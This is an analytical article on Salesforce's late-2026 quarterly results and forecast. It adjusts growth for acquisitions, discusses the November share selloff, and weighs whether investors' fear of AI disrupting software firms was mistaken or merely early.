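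Salesforce's forecast was the main disappointment. The company expected revenue of $12.14–12.29 billion in the next quarter, with a midpoint about 1% below analysts' average estimate. It expected twelve-month contracted revenue to grow by 9%, while analysts expected 11%. Even small shortfalls like these can lead to a fall of more than 10% in the share price if investors lower their expectations for long-term growth. At a 10% discount rate, cutting expected long-term growth from 5% to 4.4% lowers a company's value by about 11%.

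Earnings per share also made the quarter look better than it was. Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026) reported that net income fell 2.5% to $2.03 billion, while earnings per share rose 13%. Salesforce had been buying back $25 billion of its shares, and the difference between the two changes implies about 14% fewer shares than a year earlier. Free cash flow fell 33% to $1.5 billion, below the $1.94 billion analysts had expected.

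Much of the apparent slowdown from 13% growth to 8–10% comes from Salesforce's acquisition of Informatica in November 2025. The October 2026 quarter included Informatica's revenue, but the October 2025 quarter did not. From the January quarter onward, both years' figures include Informatica, so it no longer adds much to growth.

| | August–October 2025 | May–July 2026 | August–October 2026 | November 2026–January 2027 (forecast) |
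|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue growth as reported | 9% | 11% | 13% | 8–10% |
| Revenue growth without Informatica's contribution | 9% | About 6% | 8–9% | Close to 8–10% |
| Growth in twelve-month contracted revenue | 11% | 14% | 14% | 9% |
| Growth in all contracted revenue | 12% | 11% | 10% | – |

The first column comes from Salesforce (2025) and the second from Salesforce (2026), apart from the estimate without Informatica. The contracted revenue for October 2026 comes from 王. Informatica brought in $456 million in the July quarter and $470 million in the October quarter, adding about 4.5 percentage points to growth each time.

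Some of the remaining growth also came from acquisitions. In August Salesforce expected two other acquisitions, Contentful and Fin, to add $200 million of revenue by the end of January, or nearly one percentage point of growth over the two quarters. Without these companies, Salesforce's revenue probably grew by about 8% in the autumn, after dipping to about 6% growth in the summer and compared with 9% a year earlier. Its finance chief, Robin Washington, had said in August that growth without acquisitions would speed up in the second half of the year, and it did in the October quarter.

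Contracted revenue followed a similar pattern. In December 2025 Salesforce expected Informatica to add about four percentage points to its growth, according to Alpha Spread. On that basis, growth without Informatica fell from 11% in October 2025 to about 10% in October 2026. The forecast for January 2027 is 9%, including Contentful and Fin. The drop from 14% to 9% therefore overstates the slowdown in the business, which was one or two points a year.

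In the autumn, Salesforce completed its $3.6 billion purchase of Fin, a customer-service startup. It also agreed to buy Braze, which makes marketing software, for about $5.6 billion, and Cresta, another customer-service company, for $2.7 billion. In early November the rating agency S&P lowered Salesforce's credit rating from A+ to A, citing its acquisitions and payments to shareholders. Salesforce's future growth figures will also need to be adjusted for acquisitions.

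### The November fall

On Tuesday 17 November, Salesforce shares fell 9.45% to close at $194.52, although the company had announced no results. ServiceNow fell 6.5% and the software fund IGV fell 3.3%, according to Baystreet.ca's *What Software Stocks Like CRM, INTU, and NOW Plunged*. The sector's fall accounts for only about a third of the drop in Salesforce's share price.

AktienCheck lists two explanations that were circulating. A series of prominent technology failures had made investors worry that attackers could use AI against software companies, and fund managers were reportedly selling software shares to make room for Anthropic shares. Baystreet.ca also mentions fear of Anthropic's products and of ArtCraft, an AI-written copy of an Adobe product. Nobody reported that Salesforce had lost customers that week. The wider market was also weak.

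Investors could also find faster profit growth elsewhere. MarketWatch reported that third-quarter earnings at the S&P 500 companies outside the Magnificent Seven were on course to rise 34.7%. Analysts expected software companies' earnings to rise 20.6% in the whole of 2026. The two figures cover different periods, but software profits looked less impressive in November next to other companies' profits than they had compared with the fears of February.

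In mid-November analysts still disagreed widely about Salesforce. The average target price among 56 of them was $287, almost 50% above the market price, but the targets ranged from $165 to $475. The highest was about 2.9 times the lowest. Investors could justify both with the same forecast for next year's cash flow by assuming different growth rates after that. At a 10% discount rate, a company growing at 7.2% a year is worth about 2.9 times as much as one growing at 2%.

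### The argument that the panic was wrong

Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, Steven Tian and Stephen Henriques argued in August that investors had marked down the shares of some companies that benefit from AI as though AI would hurt them. *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't* (Henriques, 2026) gives Salesforce, Booking and IBM as examples. Salesforce's shares were then down about 20% for the year. An AI agent trying to close a sale still needs the customer's history, the contract and somewhere to record its actions, and Salesforce holds those records for many large companies. The three argue that the data AI models work on become more valuable as the models become cheaper and more alike.

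According to the article, pessimists expected early in the year that software companies would become obsolete, but by August they expected the companies to survive with lower profit margins, because raising prices would be harder and winning customers would cost more. Operating margins at Salesforce and Workday rose over the year, which counts against that prediction so far. But operating margins leave out most of the price of acquisitions, so they would not fall much if Salesforce had to buy AI startups to keep its customers.

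Two of the article's Salesforce figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The article reports that Agentforce, the company's AI agent business, had reached $1.5 billion of annual recurring revenue. But Salesforce widened the definition in the July quarter to include other AI products, such as Slackbot, so the figure is not fully comparable with the $800 million reported for January. The $1.5 billion was also only about 3% of the company's annualized revenue. The second figure, 216 trillion customer records processed in a year, measures how much data passes through Salesforce's systems, not how much customers will pay for those systems.

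By October several analysts thought the fears had been exaggerated. Adam Turnquist of LPL Financial called AI "more of an enabler" than a disruptor for many software companies. Rebecca Wettemann, who runs the research firm Valoir, said only that the SaaSpocalypse had not happened "anywhere near as fast" as some on Wall Street had expected. Hindustan Times' *AI Is Disrupting Software Companies* (2026) had similarly said in September that AI was disrupting software companies more slowly than many had feared. The results support the claim that disruption was slower than expected better than the claim that the fear was mistaken.

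### The argument that the panic was early

Many customers could not have left by the autumn because they were still under contract. Suppose that 10% of a software company's customers decided in early February to leave when their contracts ended, and that the end dates were spread evenly. The table shows how much yearly revenue the company would have lost by the end of October.

| Length of contracts | Contracts that had ended | Revenue lost by the end of October | Full 10% lost by |
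|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 75% | 7.5% | February 2027 |
| 24 months | 38% | 3.8% | February 2028 |
| 36 months | 25% | 2.5% | February 2029 |

Salesforce, whose contracts mostly run for 12 to 36 months, was growing only about one percentage point more slowly than a year before, excluding acquisitions. This small slowdown makes a loss of 7.5% unlikely. A loss of 2.5% is harder to rule out, since price rises and new AI products could have offset most of it.

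Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, told analysts in December that the company had lengthened its contracts across all types of customers, and he called its seats "durable". Longer contracts suggest that customers expect to keep using the product, but they also delay the renewals that would show whether they do. Salesforce's figures offer limited support for the claim. Contracted revenue due more than twelve months ahead was $31.7 billion in October 2026, only 5% more than a year earlier, and part of the increase came from Informatica. If customers were signing for longer, one would expect this revenue to grow faster than revenue due within twelve months, which grew by 14%. New contracts may have become longer while many older ones were nearing their end.

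AI may also become a stronger competitor. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management expects the real test to come in the second half of 2027, when new data centers could make AI coding a bigger threat to established software companies. If the new capacity ends the shortage of computing power and lowers prices, customers who decided in 2026 not to build their own tools might reconsider when their contracts come up for renewal.

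On 2 December Salesforce also released ChatGPTforce, a plugin that lets employees plan client meetings and update sales records by talking to ChatGPT. Salesforce already had similar connections to Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. It says the customer's existing permissions and controls still apply, so Salesforce remains the place where the records are stored. But the plugin adds to the risk that employers will pay for fewer seats.

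### Figures that would separate the two arguments

Several figures would give an earlier and more reliable answer than revenue growth.

| Figure | If the panic was wrong | If the panic was early |
|---|---|---|
| Customers lost at renewal | Salesforce's yearly losses stay near 8%, and ServiceNow's renewal rate near 98% | Losses rise as contracts signed before 2026 end |
| Twelve-month contracted revenue, without acquisitions and early renewals | Grows about as fast as revenue | Grows more slowly than revenue for several quarters |
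| Contracted revenue beyond twelve months | Grows faster as contracts lengthen | Grows slowly or shrinks |
| Number of seats and price per seat | Seats hold steady, or agents pay for access as well | Seats fall, and price rises cover the gap for a time |
| AI sales compared with total growth | AI sales add to growth in older products | AI sales rise while total growth does not |

The renewal figures are the most useful, because a customer whose contract is ending has to decide whether to stay. But a company could keep 98% of its customers and still shrink if each spent 5% less, so investors also need net revenue retention.

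By early December the evidence was mixed. Salesforce's underlying contract growth had slowed slightly, ServiceNow expected a larger slowdown, and Workday's AI sales were growing much faster than the company as a whole. Adobe was due to report on 9 December. Three-year contracts that customers signed just before the selloff run until early 2029.
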